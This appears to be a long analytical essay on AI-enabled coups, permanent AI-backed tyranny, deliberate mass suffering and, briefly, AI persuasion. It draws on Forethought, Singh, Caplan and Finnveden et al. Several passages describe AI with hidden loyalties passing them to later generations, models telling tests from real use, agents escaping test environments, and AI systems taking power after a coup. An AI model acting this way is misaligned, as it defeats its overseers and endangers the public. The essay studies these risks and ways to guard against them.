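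Their argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They say this is far beyond the systems of early 2025. They note broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years.

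More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a coup in one country is not normally a global catastrophe. Forethought thinks an AI-enabled coup could be far worse, because its leader could later replace even close allies with machines and rule without anyone's consent. That could lead to atrocities. If the coup took place in the country that led the world in AI, its leaders might come to control other countries too. They might also stay in power indefinitely. The claim about controlling other countries needs the most assumptions, because the country's lead would have to be so large that rival states, some with nuclear weapons, could not resist.

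### The cooperation argument

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. In 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and his attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than carry out the order.

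The third official in line did carry it out, so this check is weaker than it sounds. A plotter needs enough willing people, not a majority. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers. Even those few succeeded only because thousands of other soldiers did not intervene, so the cooperation a coup needs can be passive.

The next premise is that advanced AI could replace these people. If an AI system used as little computing power as a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker works about 1,800. Physical work is harder to automate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it accepts that robotics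 must advance significantly before robots can match people at every task.

Until then, physical force stays largely in human hands, and armies may be slow to change that. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for using it legally. Forethought expects competition between states to overcome military caution, especially when war is underway or threatened. That forecast could easily be wrong by decades, because armies have good reasons to distrust machines that might fail in battle. However, a small group might not need a fully automated army to seize power. If 60 troops were once enough, a few automated units near the capital might be too, provided that the rest of the army did not intervene.

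The last premise is that a few people might control the AI. Only a handful of organisations develop the most advanced systems, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce that number. Rival companies with powerful AI of their own could detect a plot or help to resist it, and Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project. It still sees a serious risk with several projects, partly because a company whose AI could do AI research might get far ahead of its rivals very quickly. Nobody knows whether that would happen. Rivalry between companies would also offer little protection against a head of state with authority over all of them.

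If the premises hold, a check that has limited every past seizure of power could fail, though this doesn't show that anyone would try. The risk is much the same whether or not developers learn to make AI reliably follow human intentions. If they do, someone could make it follow one person's intentions. If they don't, a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI systems with goals of their own. Forethought suggests that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took power themselves.

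### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, meaning it reliably follows that person's instructions. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis, and the head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

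Writing a better rule is difficult because leaders have legitimate authority. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may lack the information to judge between them. A leader could also give it false information. If the army trains its robots to leave such questions to their commander, the commander can use them in a coup, but training them to refuse orders they judge illegal means trusting software to interpret the constitution.

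Courts could block a president in advance from replacing civil servants with AI systems loyal to him, but in one scenario the president is popular and judges allow it under pressure. Courts depend on officials to enforce their rulings. If the AI systems had replaced those officials, no one would enforce a later ruling that the president's orders were illegal.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a government while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims in experiments, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. It thinks a hidden loyalty would currently be very hard to introduce secretly into a prominent system. However, it worries that AI may later do most of the work of building AI, with few people watching, so that one compromised generation could pass its loyalty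 on to the next. Detection may also improve. The outcome depends partly on whether outside auditors have AI as capable as the company's, and whether the company gives them enough access.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI capabilities than everyone else, perhaps to design weapons, break into military systems or find weaknesses in a constitution. The AI does not have to be loyal to anyone in particular. A company or a government may keep a new model to itself on security grounds. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (June 2026) reported that the Trump administration had temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security. That restriction, though unrelated to a coup, shows how readily a government can decide who may use a leading model.

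### Why insiders are the likeliest perpetrators

Forethought considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely perpetrators, because each already controls something a plotter would need. The head of an AI project has no army, but decides how the company trains its models and who can use them before release. This person is best placed to build a hidden loyalty into the models, especially if AI has replaced the engineers who might have noticed.

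A head of state commands an army and can openly claim, with a respectable legal argument, that military AI must obey him. He can also declare an emergency, direct contracts to particular suppliers and put AI development under government control. But he may not understand the technology, and he would depend on the people who do. Senior officers have access to weapons and secret cyber tools, and they know better than a politician how units respond to orders in practice.

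Foreign governments or junior employees could also try to compromise an AI system, but they would have to get past security that the chief executive controls. Coups are therefore hard to address through ordinary misuse policy, because a company's checks on its customers do little to stop a chief executive who can switch those checks off.

The three groups also differ in how quickly others would notice their preparations. A company that tried to build its own robot army would need factories, materials and a lot of electricity. Forethought describes a scenario in which a firm first builds a large civilian industry, then converts it to military use when the government tries to break up the firm. Forethought considers this less risky and more plausible than a chief executive building an army directly and in secret. A head of state has less to hide because governments routinely buy weapons.

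### One path through an established democracy

One of Forethought's scenarios begins when a government takes over the development of advanced AI on national security grounds. The government restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep exclusive access to the best hacking tools. The legislature could stop the process at this stage by refusing to create a single national project, or by insisting that its own experts have access. Resistance would require little sacrifice because every institution still works, but the case for it would be hard to make because nobody has done anything wrong yet and the security concern may be sincere.

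As the army replaces more soldiers with robots, it could reduce the danger by buying from several suppliers, using strong AI to find and repair security flaws before deployment, and keeping human soldiers for any operation at home. But buying from several suppliers helps only if their products differ. If the suppliers all used the same AI to design their robots, one flaw might leave most of the robots open to attack.

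The legislature then opposes the president's initiatives, and he decides to use the hacking tools against his own army. Someone else with access could refuse to help or warn the legislature. Independent reviewers might notice unusual activity in the records of how officials use the tools. In an ordinary coup, the president would need dozens of specialists for such an attack, and any of them could expose it. Here AI does their work, so fewer people can object.

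The attack disables some military systems and takes control of others, which the president uses to impose martial law. Human units and any machines the attack missed could still resist. An off-switch might also work if it did not depend on the AI's judgement and the president did not control it. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and declares himself sole leader. Officials and workers could refuse to cooperate, but this would matter less the more machines had replaced them.

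A plotter has to get through all five stages of this path. If he had an even chance at each, and the stages were independent, he would succeed about 3% of the time. But a war could weaken every safeguard at once. If it raised his chance at each stage to 80%, he would succeed about a third of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate why a long list of safeguards offers less protection if they all tend to fail in the same crisis.

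### Would replacing soldiers be enough?

Research on past coups offers a partial test of the cooperation argument. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than mainly a battle or a kind of election among officers. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that coups work this way because soldiers on the ground can rarely tell which side is winning, and choosing the wrong one is extremely dangerous.

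A small calculation makes the logic clearer. Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a probability *q* of success. If he joins and it fails, he suffers a loss *F*. If he resists and it succeeds, he suffers a loss *S*. Joining is the safer choice when

q > F / (F + S)

If joining a failed coup would be three times as bad for him as resisting a successful one, he joins once he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 75%, whatever his opinion of the plotters. Singh's account is richer, but it reaches the same surprising conclusion that plotters can win despite being unpopular or lose despite being popular.

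Coup plotters try to make victory look inevitable. Australian Outlook describes a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", which is bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A public broadcast is useful because everyone who hears it knows the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh took much of the idea from the scholar Michael Chwe.

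In one respect, Singh's theory makes AI-enabled coups look easier than Forethought's argument alone would suggest. Suppose there are ten brigades around a capital, and each has a commander who will join a coup once four other brigades have joined. If all the commanders are human, nobody moves first and the coup fails. If four of the brigades consist of machines loyal to the plotter, they move at once and the other six follow. If only three do, the human commanders don't join. A plotter might therefore need to replace only enough soldiers with machines to persuade the rest to join.

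*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how the plotters of the failed Soviet coup of 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey. If their troops had been certain to obey, they would not have had this reason to hesitate.

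Replacing soldiers with obedient machines could be enough to take power but not to keep it. The plotter would still have to deal with human units elsewhere, regional governments, power-station operators and foreign states, all of which would be judging whether he was likely to win. Machines that can capture a parliament also may not be able to run hospitals and ports. Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week, and his theory barely covers governing afterwards.

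The same logic could help defenders. If the four automated brigades reliably refused illegal orders, and everyone knew this, human commanders would expect a coup to fail and would stay out. Orbach describes a human parallel in Japan in February 1936, when rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Even the rebels regarded the emperor's authority as divine, so their support collapsed when he ordered the army to put the revolt down. Machines with a fixed and well-known loyalty to the constitution might have a similar effect.

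Orbach uses this case to argue that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. He also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Anderson (2016) similarly argues in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy. The established democracies that Forethought worries about are in the second group. Singh's definition also requires some part of the state's own military, police or security forces to take part, and it excludes attacks by mercenaries. A chief executive who used a private robot army would fall outside it, so the record of past coups provides almost no evidence about that case.

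Public resistance is harder to judge. Singh concluded that street protests rarely stop a coup, but two years after his book came out, crowds in Turkey surrounded the tanks of rebels who had seized a television station. President Erdogan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, and the coup failed. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer silence every communication channel in a modern country. AI might help plotters flood those channels with false reports, but their opponents could use it too. Crowds might have less influence on a force with no human crews, and strikes would have less effect on an economy that did not need the strikers. Forethought adds that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

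### What Claude Mythos changed

Forethought wrote about future systems, but part of its argument became more immediate in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic at first judged the model too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks.

A model like Mythos could reduce the number of allies a plotter needs to seize power. Attacking a country's digital infrastructure once took a team of experts and a lot of time. With such a model, fewer people with less skill could do it faster, perhaps in the days after a disputed election. They would not need overwhelming force if they could cause enough confusion at the right moment. Other companies are likely to match these capabilities, and freely downloadable models may eventually do so too.

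The argument is convincing about disruption but less convincing about seizing power. A small group that cut off a city's electricity would not govern the city as a result. According to Singh, the group would also have to convince officers and officials that it had won, and an attack that cut off communications could make that harder. Breaking into ordinary computers also would not give anyone command of an army that still consisted mainly of people. Mythos makes a plot easier to start, but the hardest later steps still depend on military automation.

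The incidents of 2026 suggest how large a cyberattack could become. In *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Rai reports Amodei's warning that AI agents more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei was describing agents that nobody had ordered to attack. A plotter who could direct such agents would have a powerful means of disruption, but agents that attack without orders might be difficult to direct.

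Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Apple, Google, JP Morgan Chase and other organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This narrows the opportunity for an attack, but it also lets a private company decide which institutions can protect themselves, without rules approved by any legislature. Anthropic seems to have used this power responsibly, but Forethought's warning about exclusive access would apply equally to a less responsible company in the same position.

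### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought proposes rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of power over AI. It is unsure which rules would work best. Most of its proposals have weaknesses, several of which it acknowledges.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Open loyalty to a leader | The law may be unclear in a crisis, and users can supply false facts |
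| Let independent auditors examine models and training data | Hidden loyalty | Auditors may lack full access or equally capable AI |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Hidden loyalty and mass hacking | Suppliers may all depend on one company's models |
| Divide command of military AI among several people | One person ordering a coup | Leaders may call it too slow in wartime |
| Keep and review records of how people use AI | Secret preparation by insiders | Planning a coup can look like lobbying or routine security work |
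| Share advanced capabilities with oversight bodies or the public | Exclusive access | Wider sharing can help other attackers |

Each of these safeguards may be removable by the people it restrains. A chief executive can dismiss auditors, and a president can suspend rules in an emergency. Forethought answers that some safeguards are hard for one party to remove alone. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and a legislature with access to advanced AI would resist losing it. This is true in normal times, but a contract would probably not stop a government already willing to break the constitution. That government would also control many of the bodies meant to oversee it.

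Its better reply is that most people who seize power may be opportunists. A leader who has to dismantle several safeguards first must commit himself early and in view of others, whereas one who finds himself with unlimited access may be tempted. On this view, safeguards work by preventing the opportunity from arising and don't have to withstand a determined attack. The argument is plausible, but it depends on companies planning for coups at all, and on safeguards being in place before AI can help much with one.

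Sharing capabilities is more difficult, because the risk of bioweapons and cyberattacks is a reason to limit powerful models to a few trusted people, while the risk of coups is a reason to give more people access. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing general skills such as strategic planning with the public where that is safe, and otherwise with many people in the company, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. Military research would stay under government supervision. This is sensible for a model that gives strategic advice, but less so for a model like Mythos, because every additional user who could detect a plot could also leak or misuse the model.

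### Altman's warning and the fear of a rival's coup

Altman, who heads one of the projects that Forethought worries about, warned the UN Security Council about concentrated power in September 2026. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Mediafax's Romanian report, *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, says he named excessive concentration of power as a second major risk alongside loss of human control. He added that the most important decisions could not be made only in San Francisco laboratories.

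A year earlier, a speaker had made a similar point to the Council, listing a disproportionate "economic, political or military concentration of power" among the risks of AI, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Rai describes a study published in July 2026 in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks, and concentration of power was among the five with the highest expected severity between 2025 and 2030. However, this category is broader than coups, because a company can become very powerful without overthrowing a government.

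Altman's concern is distinctive because the danger in an AI-enabled coup is likely to come from those who already hold the technology lawfully. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarised the warnings at the Council as the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of AI "getting into the wrong hands", but the second phrase does not capture this concern.

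Altman's solution is to spread access to AI. In February 2026 he said that concentrating AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*. In April, OpenAI published principles in which it promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", according to Shubham (2026), in *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands*. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wide access, because it sells access. Wide access does not determine who controls the strongest models before release, which matters more for a coup than how many people use the public version.

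He also said that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy guardian of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Warnings about AI-enabled coups could be misused in the same way. A president who believed that a company's chief executive was close to being able to seize the state might take over the company, suspend the courts that objected and call it self-defence. The chief executive might fear this and act first. Both would have sincere reasons, and those reasons would sound better as the case about AI-enabled coups became more convincing.

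This danger is plausible because past plotters have often claimed to be saving their country. It is a reason to be suspicious of any remedy that gives one party control, including a single national project meant to keep AI out of private hands. Yoshua Bengio told the same Council meeting that "the race is not a law of nature" but a product of companies' choices. He was talking about commercial competition, but a race to seize power would also depend on choices, and rivals would have less reason to race if each could verify what the others were doing.

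That would require inspections that most of the parties do not yet accept. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. Even without an international agreement, a simple test of anyone who proposes emergency measures against a rival's coup is whether the measures would also restrict the person proposing them. A president who wants inspectors inside AI companies should accept them inside his own military AI programme, and a chief executive who warns about governments should give up unreviewed access to his company's strongest model.

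## Permanent tyranny and deliberate mass suffering

A group that seizes power with the help of AI still has to keep it, and the most brutal governments of the twentieth century did not keep power for long. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By "totalitarian" he means governments that try to remake people to fit an official ideology, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand less of their subjects, have lasted much longer.

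Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. There are few cases to learn from, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one case, because each country's fall affected the others. He concludes that totalitarian governments could have lasted much longer than they did.

### How past tyrannies ended

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan thinks he would have stayed dictator for life if he had been less warlike. To remove this cause of collapse, AI would have to make a regime too strong to attack, but a rival with equally good AI would be as dangerous as before.

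Totalitarian rulers also risk defeat because their subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser with no fear of punishment might save a dictator from mistakes like this, unless he had trained it to agree with him.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors changed course. Khrushchev kept the Soviet system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan believes Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

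AI could delay succession by speeding up research on ageing, or it could take the successor's place. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that AI systems need not age and that copies in many places would survive accidents and assassins. It also cites a then-forthcoming analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Caplan could still be right if rivals remove most dictators long before old age does. In that case, longer lives would mainly help the few rulers whom nobody can remove, who are the ones relevant to permanent tyranny.

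Splits among the ruling elite are harder to prevent. Caplan regards secret sceptics inside the party as the real threat to a totalitarian regime. Senior Soviet officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. By 1985 the party struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country, so it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev and then lost control of his modest reforms. Caplan imagines future regimes screening officials with brain scans or genetic tests.

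If machines had replaced soldiers and officials, as in an AI-enabled coup, a sceptical minister would have no staff to turn against the leader. But somebody would still have the authority to instruct the machines, and if several people shared it, they could quarrel. A dictator could prevent that by giving the AI goals that nobody, including himself, could change. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to do this.

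Popular revolt mattered less than films and novels suggest. After Stalin, the Soviet leadership kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan therefore expects that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but would not make totalitarianism last much longer. But he was thinking of cameras and the two-way televisions in Orwell's *1984*. An AI system that could read every official's messages and judge their tone might find sceptics whom cameras would miss.

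Economic failure did not bring these regimes down directly either. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. But poverty hurt the regimes when it was compared with the wealth of other countries. A regime could hide the contrast by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind its rivals until they could remove it at little risk. AI could ease this dilemma by doing the research that closed countries now miss out on.

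Caplan saw a world without free countries as a more complete solution for the tyrant. Officials would have nothing better to compare their system with, and the government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states dividing the world, as in *1984*, might be almost as stable, although any region that broke away could become free and make the others look bad.

### The argument for lock-in

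Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI able to do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make an extreme form of it feasible. Applied to a tyranny, their argument has three premises:

1. The ruler can store a set of goals exactly, for as long as he likes.
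2. AI systems can pursue those goals faithfully and competently for an indefinite time.
3. No outside rival remains that could stop them.

If all three hold, the regime could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. The same methods could protect democracy or basic rights, so lock-in is not always bad.

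A written constitution can store a regime's goals, but it doesn't preserve what its writers would have thought about a new problem. A stored AI mind, or a detailed digital copy of a human one, could answer questions about cases its makers never imagined. Keeping the data intact mostly requires redundant copies. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and the system always goes with the majority. The majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, the majority of five about once in 100,000, and the majority of eleven about once in 2 billion.

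This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in a data centre, so the copies have to be far apart. With that precaution, the premise's defenders are right to call it solid.

Even instructions that are stored exactly have to be interpreted. An order to protect the nation may be clear today but obscure after a century of migration and new technology. The proposed remedy is to start several fresh copies of the original AI, describe the problem to each in a different way and compare their answers. If the copies kept disagreeing, the regime could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. A frightened enough regime could stop research in philosophy, or even all technological progress, to keep new questions from coming up.

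An AI system enforcing a regime's values would have to keep learning as it acted in the world, and what it learned might change its aims. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions rather than stored in one place, and the same may be true of AI. To limit this drift, the regime could often reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that such enforcement could last than they are of their other premises. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

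Majority votes help less here because they remove random errors, while a thousand copies of one model may share a flaw and all vote the same way. Testing is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A regime would need its systems to behave as intended for thousands of years, but in 2026 OpenAI could not keep its agents inside their test environments.

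A dominant regime would have more time than OpenAI. With no competitor to overtake it, it could use weaker AI and spend decades checking each system. If it still failed to control its AI, the likely result would be rule by the AI systems rather than a return to freedom.

The premise that one institution could remove every rival is the weakest as a forecast, because it requires uncontested military and economic dominance. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, but Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too fast for that. He thought a world government, if one formed, would begin democratically and might turn totalitarian later.

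Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows that he attributed much of the danger to political unification rather than technology.

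80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also treats the scenario as a series of unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Martin rates the scenario's plausibility as low because totalitarian states are rare, and he thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely.

Permanent tyranny may not require conquest. Surveillance that governments need to guard against dangerous uses of AI could gradually expand, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned and as one of Martin's scenarios describes. Caplan also feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would become the reason for a world government. Both concerns would apply to a global inspection regime for AI. They are reasons to keep its powers narrow and make it easy to dissolve, though it would be weak if any one government could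 dissolve it at will.

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime with no rivals could probably stay that way just by stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or leaving for space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a hack that a divided world could survive might destroy a centralised one.

### Permanent, or only very long?

The overview *What is lock-in?* includes a definition that does not require permanence, on which something is locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time. How long depends on the yearly chance of collapse. If that chance is *h* and stays the same, the probability of surviving *T* years is

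(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 90% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | About 90% |

A regime with the middle figure would easily meet Caplan's test but would end long before a million years had passed. The difference would hardly matter to its subjects, but it determines whether the regime counts as an existential catastrophe. Nobody could use historical records to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, so the claim about millions of years depends entirely on engineering arguments about machines nobody has built.

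Even a prominent supporter, Karnofsky (2021), called lock-in a weak point in his own case that this century could shape the very long-term future. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which is much more thorough but does not provide the missing evidence.

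A contributor to the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* doubted that such a state could last a hundred generations, because chance in heredity and bad marriages ruin a dynasty's plans within a few generations. Another replied that a regime might use genetic engineering to make people docile. The first contributor's point is a good argument against hereditary rule, but a regime run by copied software would not need heirs.

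*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people who hand important decisions to AI have not necessarily lost power for good, because they may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain why people would have no realistic way to regain control. The three premises are an attempt at such an explanation, but they apply only to a regime that already dominates the world.

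### How far today's surveillance is from this

Governments already use AI to recognise faces and filter what people write online. This helps them find dissidents, but humans still make the arrests, guard the prisons and command the army. Today's tools therefore deal mainly with popular dissent, which Caplan considered a minor threat to totalitarian rule. They help much less with succession and not at all with foreign rivals.

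The cost of watching everyone also shows how far off total AI surveillance is. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about $10 an hour would rent computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8.2 billion people, running day and night, would cost about $720 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. They also noted that enough chips existed for only a few million such watchers.

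But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the bill to between $2.4 trillion and $120 trillion. A regime also doesn't have to watch everyone. Constant surveillance of 100,000 senior officials and officers would cost about $9 billion a year at 2022 prices, which many states could afford. If Caplan is right that the elite is the real danger to a tyrant, surveillance of this group would also help the tyrant most.

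The price covers only the hardware, and the watchers would also need human-level judgement and dependable loyalty. So AI could well strengthen existing dictatorships some time before it could make one permanent.

### Rulers who want people to suffer

A permanent tyranny might still be fairly gentle. Caplan notes that only a small part of the brutality of totalitarian regimes was necessary to keep them in power. Most of it served to change how people behaved, and a regime with drugs or genetic engineering that made people docile could do that without much violence. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would similarly reduce the need to terrorise them. Such a regime would inflict suffering on a vast scale only if its rulers wanted the suffering or found some use for it.

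Researchers call such outcomes s-risks, short for risks of astronomical suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on rulers with strong "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard to morality), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). One of its examples is Hitler. He had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film of it repeatedly, though it is hard to separate sadism from revenge in such a case.

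Such rulers have so far needed many helpers. Prison guards are limited in number, and they get tired, refuse orders or take pity. AI could remove that limit. Althaus and Baumann worry most about a malevolent ruler who gains control of the Earth with obedient AI and becomes immortal by copying his mind into a computer, leaving nobody able to restrain him. Without such technology, a cruel ruler eventually has a successor, who may be milder, as Khrushchev was after Stalin. Under lock-in, one person's character could determine what happens to everyone for as long as the regime lasted.

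Fanatics might produce the same result without enjoying it. In Martin's scenario "Hell on Earth", ideologies that glorify suffering spread unusually well, partly because determined groups promote them, and permanently change what people value. The scenario requires more powerful persuasion than anyone has demonstrated.

Suffering can also be useful as a threat. A ruler who wants a concession from a rival might threaten to torture prisoners or the rival's own citizens. A rival who thinks only about costs will give in when

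p × H > D

Here *p* is the chance that the ruler would carry out the threat, *H* is the harm and *D* is the rival's loss from giving in. If the rival thinks that chance is 1%, the harm has to be more than 100 times as large as the loss for the threat to work. A ruler whose threats are doubted therefore has a reason to threaten something enormous, or to carry out smaller threats first. The totalitarian regimes in Caplan's account made their threats credible mainly by carrying them out on a massive scale.

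Rivals can reduce the incentive to make threats by refusing to reward them, but this takes a firm commitment, and a ruler may not believe that commitment until he has tested it. Malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. Althaus and Baumann add that AI systems might inherit these habits from the people who build them.

A cruel regime could cause suffering on an astronomical scale only if it spread through space or created huge numbers of digital minds that can suffer. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but Finnveden and colleagues warn that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems might itself be a moral catastrophe, even if no one intended cruelty.

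### Objections to planning for it

Very few people enjoy torture, and Althaus and Baumann agree that the type of person they fear is uncommon. But they argue that malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, because narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power. Suppose, as an illustration, that one person in a thousand had such traits and that they were ten times as common among rulers. Then only one ruler in 100 would have them, and that ruler would matter mainly if his rule could not end.

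The historical evidence is also doubtful. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook the same signs in those who did good. Extremist ideology or political instability may explain the atrocities better than personality. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both problems and call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers "fairly weak". Still, they offer reasonable counterexamples in autocrats such as Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power and used it much less destructively.

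These scenarios are too speculative to justify a special programme against an immortal, sadistic ruler, but some precautions make sense for other reasons. Measures that prevent coups would also stop a sadist from taking power in one, and Caplan's advice to preserve competition between governments would be sound even if nobody ever attempted a world state.

Screening leaders for malevolence is a more specific but less convincing proposal. Existing tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Many studies of psychopaths used prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths who avoid getting caught. Althaus and Baumann want tests that people cannot manipulate, perhaps based partly on what former colleagues report. If such tests existed, a government could use them to disqualify its opponents, so whoever ran them would need as much supervision as the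 candidates.

The last objection is to ranking these outcomes as worse than extinction. Caplan says only that an eternity of totalitarianism would "perhaps" be worse, and Martin acknowledges that the severity of some long-term outcomes depends on whether one gives suffering special weight or treats it as the counterpart of happiness. Disagreement is narrowest over the case where every life contains almost nothing but torment, since most people who are willing to compare existence with non-existence would prefer that nobody lived such a life.

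Mixed cases divide people much more. Under one such regime, 99% of the population might live comfortably while 1% suffer terribly for the ruler's amusement. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering may judge this world better than an empty one, but someone who thinks no amount of comfort can compensate for torture will not. Others may refuse to rank any surviving population below extinction because survivors might one day free themselves. That hope is reasonable for any tyranny in the historical record. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, three-quarters were still alive after three years. If all three premises of the lock-in argument were true, survivors could never free themselves, and the ranking would depend on how they lived.

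## Mass manipulation and the loss of shared facts

A ruler who could change what people believe would have less need to frighten or watch them. Martin's scenario in which cruel ideologies take over a society depends on persuasion this strong, as would a gentler tyranny whose subjects never thought of objecting. Researchers can test AI persuasion directly, unlike coups or permanent tyranny, and have now done so with tens of thousands of people.

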